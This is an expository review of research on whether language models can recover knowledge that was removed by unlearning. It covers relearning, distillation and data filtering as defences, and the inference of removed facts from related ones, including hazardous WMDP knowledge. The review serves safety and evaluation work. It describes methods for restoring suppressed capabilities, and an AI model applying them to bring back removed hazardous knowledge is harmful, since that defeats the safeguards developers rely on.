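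In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1996) found that training on a new, unrelated set of associations usually improves imperfect recall of an old set. They attribute this to the large number of dimensions in which weights can move, which makes the direction from the old solution to the new one almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the weights drifted. A straight path from the drifted weights to the new solution therefore passes closer to the old solution before leading away from it. Stone and Jupp describe this kind of recovery as usually small and transient.

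### When the weights decay instead

The effect of relearning some items on the others depends heavily on the kind of forgetting. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008), the weights shrink towards zero instead of drifting, and relearning some items then makes the others worse.

If every weight shrinks by a fraction k, the errors on the two items are −kd₁ and −kd₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the targets. After the network relearns item 2, the squared error on item 1 is

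k²(d₁ − d₂ cos θ)²

Suppose the targets are unrelated, average zero and have the same average square, D. Relearning one item then raises the expected squared error on the other from k²D to k²D(1 + cos²θ). With a cosine of 0.8, this is a 64% increase, the same percentage by which relearning one item lowered the expected squared error on the other after drift.

After decay, every output is too close to zero. The output must rise for an item with a target of 3 and fall for an item with a target of −3, so if their inputs are similar, a correction for one may be wrong for the other. If two similar inputs have the same target, relearning one reduces the squared error on the other to k²d²(1 − cos θ)², which is 4% of its previous value when cos θ is 0.8.

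Deliberate unlearning changes the weights in whatever way most affects the removed items, unlike random drift or uniform decay, so this theory can't predict how much relearning will restore. It does suggest that the amount depends on how the unlearning method changed the weights, as well as on how similar the items are.

### Which items bring back the most

In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) tested a more realistic network that had learned to turn 40 short written words into patterns of features representing their meanings. Plaut removed connections until the network read only about 20% of the words correctly, then retrained it on half the words.

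When the damage was to connections that refine the meaning, accuracy on the half of the words that weren't retrained rose from 20% to 68%. When the damage was to connections near the written input, accuracy on those words didn't improve at all. Plaut's explanation is that words with similar meanings need similar refinements, so relearning one word corrects weights that the others also use. Near the input, the network has to process "cat" and "cot" very differently even though they look alike. Differences in the location of damage might explain why therapy on some words improves untreated words in some patients but not in others.

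In a second simulation, Plaut made up 100 words, half with meanings close to a common prototype and half with meanings further from it. Retraining on the atypical words brought back more of the untreated words than retraining on the typical ones, mainly because retraining on typical words harmed the untreated atypical ones. Atypical words are widely scattered, so their average can lie near the prototype and the typical words around it, but the average of the typical words is still far from the atypical ones. The longer journal version, Plaut (1996), also recommends atypical words for therapy.

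If the same holds for unlearned models, an audit that retrains only on typical removed items could miss knowledge that retraining on atypical ones would restore. This is a guess, because Plaut's second network learned artificial words from a single category.

### Training on some removed facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger brought this kind of test to language models in 2024. They chose facts that are practically impossible to infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then trained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. They used multiple-choice questions on four subjects:

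| Questions | What the model had to know | When it learned this |
|---|---|---|
| Years | When events of the 20th century happened | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions from separate groups of subjects | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Facts relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | The birth years of invented people | Extra training just before the experiment |

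WMDP is a standard test of hazardous knowledge. Many of its questions overlap, so Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of 3,260. Their main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the later training and testing, so the later training didn't just reverse the unlearning on the same text.

The experiments used three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the facts to be removed while training it on text to be retained. RMU distorts the model's internal activations when the model processes the material to be removed. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The main comparison used versions of the model that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained knowledge.

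For the facts learned in pretraining, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This figure doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 80% on four-choice questions and the unlearned one recovers to 70.4%, the recovery rate is 88%, but random guessing would already give a rate of 31%. The unlearned model has recovered about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing, which scores 25%.

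Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. Even when RMU damaged the model enough to cut its accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%, retraining still restored much of its accuracy on the removed years.

To check that the facts were independent, Deeb and Roger trained a model that had never seen the invented birthdays on four fifths of them. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, not much better than guessing. They could not run this check on the other datasets, because they had no model that had never learned those facts. Instead, they relied on their choice of questions to keep the facts independent, which seems reasonable for the years of unrelated events but less certain for exam questions.

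For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate stayed high only after RMU. After the other two methods it was below 35%, which may be little more than guessing. Retraining did recover the facts in an earlier version of the dataset, where some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short period of extra training stores facts superficially, so unlearning can reverse it more easily. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

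### How facts could share a switch

The random network in Stone and Jupp's theory can't explain recovery on this scale. Relearning 628 random items in a network with 8 billion weights would remove less than a ten-millionth of the error on the others. The model can't have inferred much about the other facts from the relearned ones either, if the facts are as independent as Deeb and Roger intended. A more likely explanation is that unlearning suppressed all the removed facts in much the same way, and that retraining on some of them lifted the suppression for the rest.

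An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model's score for the right answer to question i is g × kᵢ, where kᵢ is what the weights store about that fact and g is a factor that all the removed facts share. At first g is 1 and each kᵢ is 4, so every score is 4. Unlearning then lowers the total score of 785 facts. A small change in g changes this total by 785 × 4 = 3,140 times that amount, while the same change in one kᵢ changes the total only by that amount. Gradient methods change each quantity in proportion to its effect on the total, so a step that lowers g from 1 to 0.06 lowers each kᵢ only from 4 to 3.9997. Every score falls to about 0.2, even though what the weights store about each fact has barely changed.

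Retraining on 628 of the facts mostly raises g again, for the same reason, and this restores the other 157. In a model that never learned those 157, their kᵢ would be 0, so raising g would not restore them. This matches the result with the invented birthdays, where training on some of them barely helped with the rest in a model that had never learned those.

Unlearning has to suppress some facts without affecting the knowledge to be retained, so Deeb and Roger tested a harder case. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then removed some of them by changing only the second half, while training it to retain other birthdays. The removed birthdays were therefore still stored in the first half, and the retention training kept the model from suppressing birthdays in general. Accuracy on the removed birthdays was 35% after unlearning and rose to 83%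 after retraining on some of them.

The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method suppressed each fact separately, say in a different layer, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. A low recovery rate is therefore only weak evidence that a removal succeeded, although a high one is good evidence that it failed.

### Where a pruned concept comes back

A switch would leave the removed concept in place, but if a developer deletes the neurons that represent the concept, the model has to rebuild it elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied where this happens in three small models from 2019 they had trained to pick out names in text. They ranked the neurons by how strongly each responded to place names and set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained the models on the whole task, including place names.

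In DistilBERT, one of the three models, pruning reduced the overall score for recognising names from 0.937 to 0.034, and retraining for two passes through the data raised it to 0.915. Before pruning, the neurons that responded most to place names were concentrated in the last layer. After retraining, they were most common two layers earlier, and they tended to be neurons that had previously responded to similar words. One neuron, for example, had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after two passes it responded to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". By the end of retraining, it responded to a mixture of old and new words.

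This suggests that a removed concept can be rebuilt from its neighbours, but the evidence is limited. Lo and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the words that most activated a neuron before and after retraining. A neuron that had hardly changed would also score highly, and in DistilGPT2, another of the models, most neurons scored highly whether or not they had picked up place names. Lo and colleagues also warn against drawing a definite link.

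The return of place names also doesn't show that the pruned model had retained them. The retraining data contained place names, and recovery in two passes isn't obviously fast when the original training on this task took only three. In DistilGPT2, deleting the chosen neurons did less damage than deleting the same number at random, which casts doubt on how well the ranking located the concept in that model.

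### Recovery through unrelated training

Deeb and Roger's retraining used facts that the developer had also tried to remove. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on retained material alone can be enough to bring back removed concepts. The study used two-layer networks small enough for the researchers to read from the weights what each network had learned. Each network learned to answer "yes" whenever an input satisfied at least one of several clauses, each of which stood for a concept. One clause might require variables 1, 2, 3 and 4 all to be true, and another might require variables 5, 6, 7 and 8.

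They removed a clause in three ways. Gradient ascent raised the network's error on the clause. The task-vector method trained a copy of the network to recognise the clause more strongly, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. The third method trained a randomly initialised network to imitate the original on data without the clause. They chose settings that removed all recognition of the clause while preserving recognition of the other clauses as well as possible.

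Then they trained each network on the retained clauses only and counted how often it again recognised at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied the removed one:

| Removal method | Clauses with separate variables | Clauses with some shared variables |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% |
| Imitation from random weights | 0% | 6% |

Recovery was more common when the removed clause shared variables with others, which is consistent with the theory of overlapping inputs. The networks in the last row, which also serve roughly as retrained references, almost never came to recognise the clause, so the other networks must have relied on something left over from their original training. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method had hardly changed the direction of the weights that encoded the clause, while the corresponding weights in the imitating networks were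 almost unrelated to the original ones.

Kodama and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning reverses the erasure or just disturbs the weights until the clause reappears. They split each neuron's weight change during fine-tuning into a part parallel to the change from erasure and a part perpendicular to it. When the networks trained on retained clauses after task-vector erasure, the parallel part averaged at least 96% of the size of the whole change. For a random change to four weights, the parallel part would average about 42%.

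This is strong evidence that fine-tuning did more than jostle the weights, but weaker evidence that it moved them back along the same path. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so erasure and fine-tuning may each change all their weights by similar amounts. Any two changes of that kind are parallel, even if one doesn't reverse the other. The measure also gives the same value whether the weights move back or further away. The networks also recognised the clause again, which is better evidence that the weights moved back.

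Language models can behave similarly, though not with every kind of unrelated data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover removed content when developers fine-tune them on harmless data that doesn't contain it, and attributes this to syntax. If so, the form of the training text can matter as well as its subject.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on a small amount of removed or related material from one part of WMDP also restored the other. For example, training on biology restored knowledge of cybersecurity, although the two subjects have little in common. Fine-tuning on irrelevant material restored neither. The unlearning method misdirects the model's internal representations, much as RMU does. These results would be expected if it had suppressed both subjects through a common mechanism that irrelevant text didn't disturb.

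### Newer methods against relearning

Relearning was still a problem for unlearning methods in 2026. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each after an attempt to remove the knowledge that the WMDP benchmark tests. After modest further training, the version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30.

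Some of the other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had badly damaged their general ability. A model damaged this way may fail to relearn the removed knowledge, which would look like successful unlearning in a test of that knowledge alone. An auditor therefore also needs to test the model on unrelated material.

*BLADE* (2026) acknowledges that its new method and a rival both become less effective after a single pass of fine-tuning on the removed data. The new method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed relearning more than several older methods did, but the model still relearned the removed data faster than a model retrained without it.

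Both tests train on the removed facts themselves, so some improvement is inevitable. They also use TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors that researchers first teach the model. If Deeb and Roger are right about facts added by extra training, the same methods could do worse on knowledge from pretraining.

### Starting again from random weights

In Kodama and colleagues' experiment, the networks trained from random weights to imitate the original resisted recovery. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) had already proposed this kind of training as a defence for language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new model from random weights to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. If the unlearned model retains knowledge that doesn't appear in its outputs, the new model has little opportunity to learn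 it.

Lee and colleagues first asked whether better unlearning could make this unnecessary. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same reference, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. They got the same result with arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

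Even a model whose outputs match those of the retrained reference can still hold hidden knowledge in its weights. SCRUB had the reverse problem: it was easy to detect from its outputs, but the removed class of cars was hard to recover.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the perfect reference with models that had undergone three practical unlearning methods. Distilling these into new models slowed relearning considerably, in some cases almost to the rate of a model trained without the removed data. The result depended on how well the initial unlearning had worked. On arithmetic, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the retained problems and 6.8% on the removed ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that makes the model's answers on removed material as uncertain as possible. The model distilled after RMU resisted relearning less than the one distilled after the other method, but more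 than the model treated with RMU alone. A student can learn whatever the teacher's outputs reveal, as Hinton's student did with the digit 3, so distillation can't make up for unlearning that leaves the removed knowledge in those outputs.

The obvious drawback is the cost of training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. Each weight θ in the copy becomes

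(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old weight to discard. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.3 give 0.2 + 0.018 = 0.218. The damaged copy then learns to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. A larger α makes the removed knowledge harder to relearn but takes more training to repair.

Most of the benefit came from discarding the old weights, and the amount of noise mattered less. Shrinking all the weights could also work. This shrinking resembles the decay in Stone and Jupp's second theory, where relearning some items harms the others. Lee and colleagues, however, attribute the benefit to general damage that later training repairs only for the retained abilities.

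At its strongest setting, the method made relearning about as slow as in a model retrained on filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. These figures come from the experiments with small models on languages and arithmetic.

The advantage was less clear when Lee and colleagues tried to remove the hazardous knowledge in WMDP from Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion weights. The method slowed relearning, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues used a mild setting that discarded only a quarter of each weight. They trained the model on 0.015% as much text as its developer had originally used, and they think this explains the weaker result. A developer with more computing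 power might do better, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this on a large model.

A damaged copy also keeps part of the old weights. In the experiments with meaningless outputs, a student with the same starting weights as its teacher could pick up knowledge that the outputs don't appear to contain. Starting from completely random weights makes this less likely, which is another reason to do so when the developer can afford it.

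Distillation doesn't necessarily hide that a developer removed something. The new model learns to imitate the unlearned one, including any strange answers that unlearning produced. If unlearning makes the first model unusually uncertain about Korean, the new one probably will be too, even if nobody can easily get it to speak the language again.

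## Inferring removed facts from related facts in language models

Most facts are more closely related than the ones in Deeb and Roger's tests. If a developer removes from a model the fact that Ron and Ginny, characters in the Harry Potter books, are siblings, anyone who knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both can still work it out. Connections between facts might also affect whether the removal works, since a fact that comes up in many contexts may be harder to suppress.

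### Whether well-connected facts survive

Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether a fact's connections predict whether a model can still recall it after unlearning. They built one graph for the Harry Potter books and another for US senators from 2000 to 2010, linking two people, places or things whenever the source text mentions them together. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 entries and 35,922 links, and the senators' graph has 1,550 entries and 53,835 links.

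They then scored 1,200 prompts on each subject by the names each contains. A few central characters or senators serve as anchors. Each mention of an anchor adds 1 to the score, and each mention of anything else adds 0.85ʰ, where h is the number of links between it and the nearest anchor. A prompt that mentions Harry and a minor character two links away, once each, scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72. Other language models judged how much of each response was factual.

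The researchers compared two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. "Who's Harry Potter" trains a model to continue the removed text with generic words. The other method uses gradient ascent on the removed text, with a penalty that keeps the model's probabilities on retained text close to the original ones.

| Stage | Correlation between a prompt's score and factual recall |
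|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After "Who's Harry Potter" | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with a penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 |

Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact is easier to recall because more routes lead to it. On this view, "Who's Harry Potter" mostly changes the model's outputs and leaves the routes in place, so well-connected facts keep some of their advantage in recall.

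Gradient ascent reverses the advantage of connected facts over isolated ones, a result the paper attributes to shared weights. Suppose that unlearning lowers the score of every removed fact by 0.6, and that a connected fact loses another 0.3 for each of nine removed facts that use some of the same weights. If the connected fact starts at 5 and an isolated one at 3, they end at 1.7 and 2.4. Without the extra loss, the connected fact would still score higher.

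The effect after gradient ascent is consistent but small. A correlation of −0.14 to −0.25 accounts for only 2% to 6% of the variance in recall, compared with 15% to 26% before unlearning. "Who's Harry Potter" removed very little in some cases. For example, the largest model's recall of facts about senators fell only from 55.5% to 50.6%, so it would be surprising if the original correlation had disappeared.

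### Adding names to a prompt

To test whether the connections cause the difference in recall, Shah and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts on each subject. The new versions named more people and things, or fewer, and had to pass an automatic check that the meaning was similar. The share of factual content changed as follows:

| Change to the prompts | After "Who's Harry Potter" | After gradient ascent with a penalty |
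|---|---|---|
| Names added to low-scoring prompts | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Names removed from high-scoring prompts | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

Shah and colleagues take this as proof that entanglement affects recall. But a prompt with more names also contains more clues. One original prompt reads "Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during the battle." The rewritten version names the spell, two of the friends, the place and the battle, so the model no longer has to recall them. The judges had to estimate what percentage of the response was factual, and their instructions included no correct answer for comparison. A model could therefore score well by repeating the names and adding a few true remarks. This might explain all the results for "Who's Harry Potter".

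Adding names to the prompt reduced recall after gradient ascent, which the names' usefulness as clues can't explain. Gradient ascent trains the model against text full of these names, so a prompt that contains more of them may trigger more suppression. A vague prompt about "several senators" might avoid the suppression and get a general but true answer.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, provide some support for this explanation. To see which words a model relies on, they left out each word of a question in turn and measured how much less likely the answer became. For questions about news articles, unlearned models relied on much the same words as before in about 70% of the cases where they still answered correctly, but in only 35% of the cases where they didn't. For multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology,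 the figures were much closer, at 24% and 18%. Unlearning seems to weaken the association between certain words in the prompt and the right answer. If so, rewording the prompt can change the answer even if the model doesn't use the fact's connections to other facts.

The starting values are also puzzling because, after gradient ascent, the high-scoring prompts began at 0.37 and the low-scoring ones at 0.13, while a negative correlation would suggest the opposite. The experiment still shows that the names in a prompt affect what an unlearned model recalls, and that the direction of the effect depends on the method. To test the effect of a fact's own connections, one could compare equally specific prompts about different facts, or add names that give no hint of the answer.

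A developer may still find the score useful as a warning. Shah and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict factual recall from the prompt's score and wording, the subject, the unlearning method and the size of the language model. Given one prompt that led to recall and one that didn't, it ranked the first higher 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 69% when they fitted it to Harry Potter and tested it on senators, and to 65% the other way round.

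### Working out that City 50337 is Paris

A model that has never read a fact may still have seen plenty of indirect evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can combine such evidence to infer the fact. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with each city's name replaced by a code such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another place, and none revealed which city a code stood for.

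For each coded place, they used 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't just name a nearby city. They added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred. With five wordings of each question and some comparisons among the coded places, the dataset had 25,225 examples.

When they asked the model to name the city behind a code, it was right 56% of the time on average over ten training runs. A model might often say "Paris" because Paris is famous, so they also measured how often it gave each name when asked about random codes. A model that had learned the five names but not which code each matched would score 20% on this baseline. The trained model could also use what it had inferred. Given five dishes, with the wrong ones from neighbouring countries, it assigned an average probability of 57% to the dish from the right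 country.

The researchers also tested a GPT-3.5 model that had not been trained on the examples, with up to 200 of them in its prompt. It did no better than the baseline, which suggests that the trained models had combined the evidence during training rather than while answering.

The trained models predicted distances to new cities more than 2,000 km away with an average error of 283 km. This error does not measure how precisely the models located Paris. A surveyor could locate Paris to within roughly 10 km from the same data, because the random errors have a standard deviation of about 115 km and would largely cancel over 500 distances in different directions.

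The models relied heavily on a preference for famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 guessed Istanbul, about 350 km away, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues chose five very large cities for this reason, so the models would probably score below 56% on an ordinary town.

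GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to identify which city the code stood for. If OpenAI had removed Paris from the original training data, the distances would still have given the city's location, but not its name or food.

In another task, models trained on the results of single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands on heads 70% or 80% of the time. The probabilities the models gave to the two options showed which coin they had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4. GPT-4 was also better at naming the hidden cities, with an average distance error of about 180 km.

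Treutlein and colleagues thought these models were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that matter for safety. Current models are far stronger, so that conclusion may no longer hold. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the idea to models that use facts from earlier in their training to interpret examples they see later. It also cites evidence that models can describe a behaviour they learned only from examples.

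However, models don't always infer even simple facts. *Behemoth* (2026) describes an experiment with invented facts modelled on statements such as "Mary works at Acme Corp", "Acme is located in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Each person's home town could be inferred from their employer and its location, so a model didn't need to store it separately. Yet including the home towns reduced the number of people that a model could learn by a third, to about 80,000. With 400 companies and 40 towns, a rough count of bits suggests that storing every home town separately would have reduced the number by 38%, so the model seems to have inferred few of the home towns.

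A language model can store a fact directly and also store other facts that imply it. If a developer deletes the direct copy, an adversary can still ask about the other facts and infer the deleted one, even if the model never makes that inference itself.

### Deducing a fact from its relatives

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a removal "deep" only if nobody can deduce the fact from what remains. In one of their examples, Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, who is also Wyatt Ross's father. It follows that Wyatt is Camila's child, at least if there are no stepchildren. Let K be everything the model knew, U the facts that unlearning removed and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions. Removal of a fact k is deep if

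k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U is what remains and Ω is the set of everything that follows from it, including the remaining facts themselves.

If the remaining facts imply k, erasing the model's stored copy of k can't satisfy this condition, because the deduction doesn't use that copy. The developer has to remove at least one premise from every deduction of k. If other facts imply a removed premise, the developer has to block the deduction of that premise in the same way.

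To measure how many other facts must be removed to stop a deleted fact from being deduced, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules such as "a sister's father is also one's own". A single fact could require removing more than ten others, though two of the rules count a child's husband or wife as another child, which may inflate that number. There is usually a choice of which facts to remove. For over half of the facts, the researchers found between six and 17 different sets that would work, none containing an unnecessary removal.

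They trained four language models on these families and tried four unlearning methods on 55 facts, one at a time. No method removed at least 80% of a sufficient set while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. Gradient ascent on a Llama 2 model came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts when it removed at least 80% of the set. Unlearning damaged facts about relationships more than facts about birthplaces and jobs. Even removing 80% of the set may not be enough, because the target fact can still be deduced if a single combination of facts that implies it remains.

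*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) proposes a test with six types of inference. Besides chains of implications, these include replacing a name with another name for the same thing and ruling out all the alternatives. A developer who removes a fact might therefore also have to look for statements that the alternatives are false.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used facts from YAGO, a large database built partly from Wikipedia. For each of two models, they tried to remove 200 facts, then collected related facts that the model still knew. Because many real-world inferences are only probable, another language model rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these related facts supported the removed one. In most cases, unlearning looked at least 20% less effective on this measure than when they asked about the fact directly.

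One removed fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model's confidence in this had become low, but it retained the fact that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, which owns Brookfield Place. This makes the removed fact plausible but doesn't prove it, since the owner could have hired another firm for that building. The judge also started with the removed fact and only had to assess the support for it, which is easier than the task many adversaries would face. An adversary who doesn't know the architect would have to consider every firm with a link to the building or its owner.

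These deductions don't count as traces if a reference model retrained without the removed data would also allow them. A model trained on everything except the sentence about Camila and Wyatt would still encode who Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are. Leaving the deduction possible might be acceptable to someone who wants to remove the effect of certain training data, but not to someone who wants to keep the relationship secret.

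### Blocking every route

Removing every fact that supports the target would also remove many that are useful for other purposes. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) look for the set of facts whose removal breaks every route to the target while losing as little as possible. They search for routes by asking the model about people and things related to the target, and by decoding its internal representations to find related names that it doesn't mention. They use the model's confidence in each fact to measure how much removing it would lose, then choose the set with the lowest total, known as a minimum cut.

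Suppose the model assigns 90% confidence to Arthur being Ron's father and 80% to his being Ginny's, and 90% and 70% to Molly being their mother. To hide that Ron and Ginny are siblings, the developer has to remove at least one fact about each parent. Removing both facts about Ginny's parents does this with the smallest total loss of confidence, 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, compared with 3.3 for removing all four facts. The shared surname would still be a clue, though, and an adversary might notice that the model can name the parents of every Weasley child except Ginny.

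Wang and colleagues tested this on two recent models, using 100 Harry Potter facts for each. The next table gives results for an unlearning method that makes the removed answers less likely than they were in the original model, while continuing to train on retained facts. The first score is 1 if every known route contains at least one fact that the model now gets wrong, and 0 if the model is as confident as before. The second is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model still gives the same answer to.

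| What the developer removes | Qwen3.5-27B: routes weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: routes weakened | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

The minimum cut worked well for Qwen but left many of Gemma's routes largely intact. Removing the target facts alone weakened some routes in both models, so unlearning a fact can damage the facts around it by accident. With plain gradient ascent, removing all the supporting facts from Gemma changed every nearby answer and reduced its score on a reasoning test to zero.

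The search also misses routes. It found 1,376 usable routes in Gemma, compared with 2,794 in a graph built from the books. Removing more targets made the problem harder. For Qwen, the average score for weakened routes fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps partly because the search found fewer of the routes to the additional targets.

### Leaving a subject out of training

A developer training a new model can leave a whole subject out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text related to biological threats when training models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge. The models scored at chance on questions about the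 filtered subject when they couldn't compare the possible answers.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, over ten times as many as models with earlier defences applied after training. Training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid a defence that scrambles a trained model's internal activations on harmful text. A filtered model has no suppressed knowledge to restore, so it has to learn the subject.

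This is compatible with the Paris experiment, because a filter that drops whole documents on a subject also removes many related facts, whereas Treutlein and colleagues supplied hundreds of clues. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language.

The researchers didn't test whether a stronger model could infer the missing facts from the biology that remained. Their own models had limited ability. Even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on a standard test of the subject, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore also used a version without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so an adversary who finds the relevant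 premises elsewhere may be able to get a filtered model to reason from them.

### Siblings and birthdays

Related facts can reveal a removed fact only to the extent that they narrow down the possible answers. If Y is the removed fact and K is what remains, the mutual information between them is the uncertainty about Y before anyone sees K, minus the uncertainty afterwards:

I(Y; K) = H(Y) − H(Y | K)

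In the following invented examples, all the possible answers are equally likely:

| Removed fact | What related facts show | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two people are siblings | They have the same parents | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Birth year, within one century | The mother's age leaves 20 possible years | 6.6 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Birthday, out of 365 days | Nothing relevant | 8.5 bits | 8.5 bits |

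A model that still knows Ron and Ginny are siblings after unlearning may have kept that fact or deduced it from knowing who their parents are. To avoid this ambiguity, Deeb and Roger tested for leftover information with arbitrary facts.

But arbitrary facts can sometimes be inferred too. Nobody could have guessed from general knowledge that "City 50337" meant Paris, because the number was random. A model could work it out only because Treutlein and colleagues wrote thousands of statements that depended on the code's meaning. Similarly, a dated photograph of a birthday party can reveal someone's birthday, and their star sign alone narrows it down to about 30 days. To keep a birthday secret, a developer has to find the statements that depend on it as well as those that state it.
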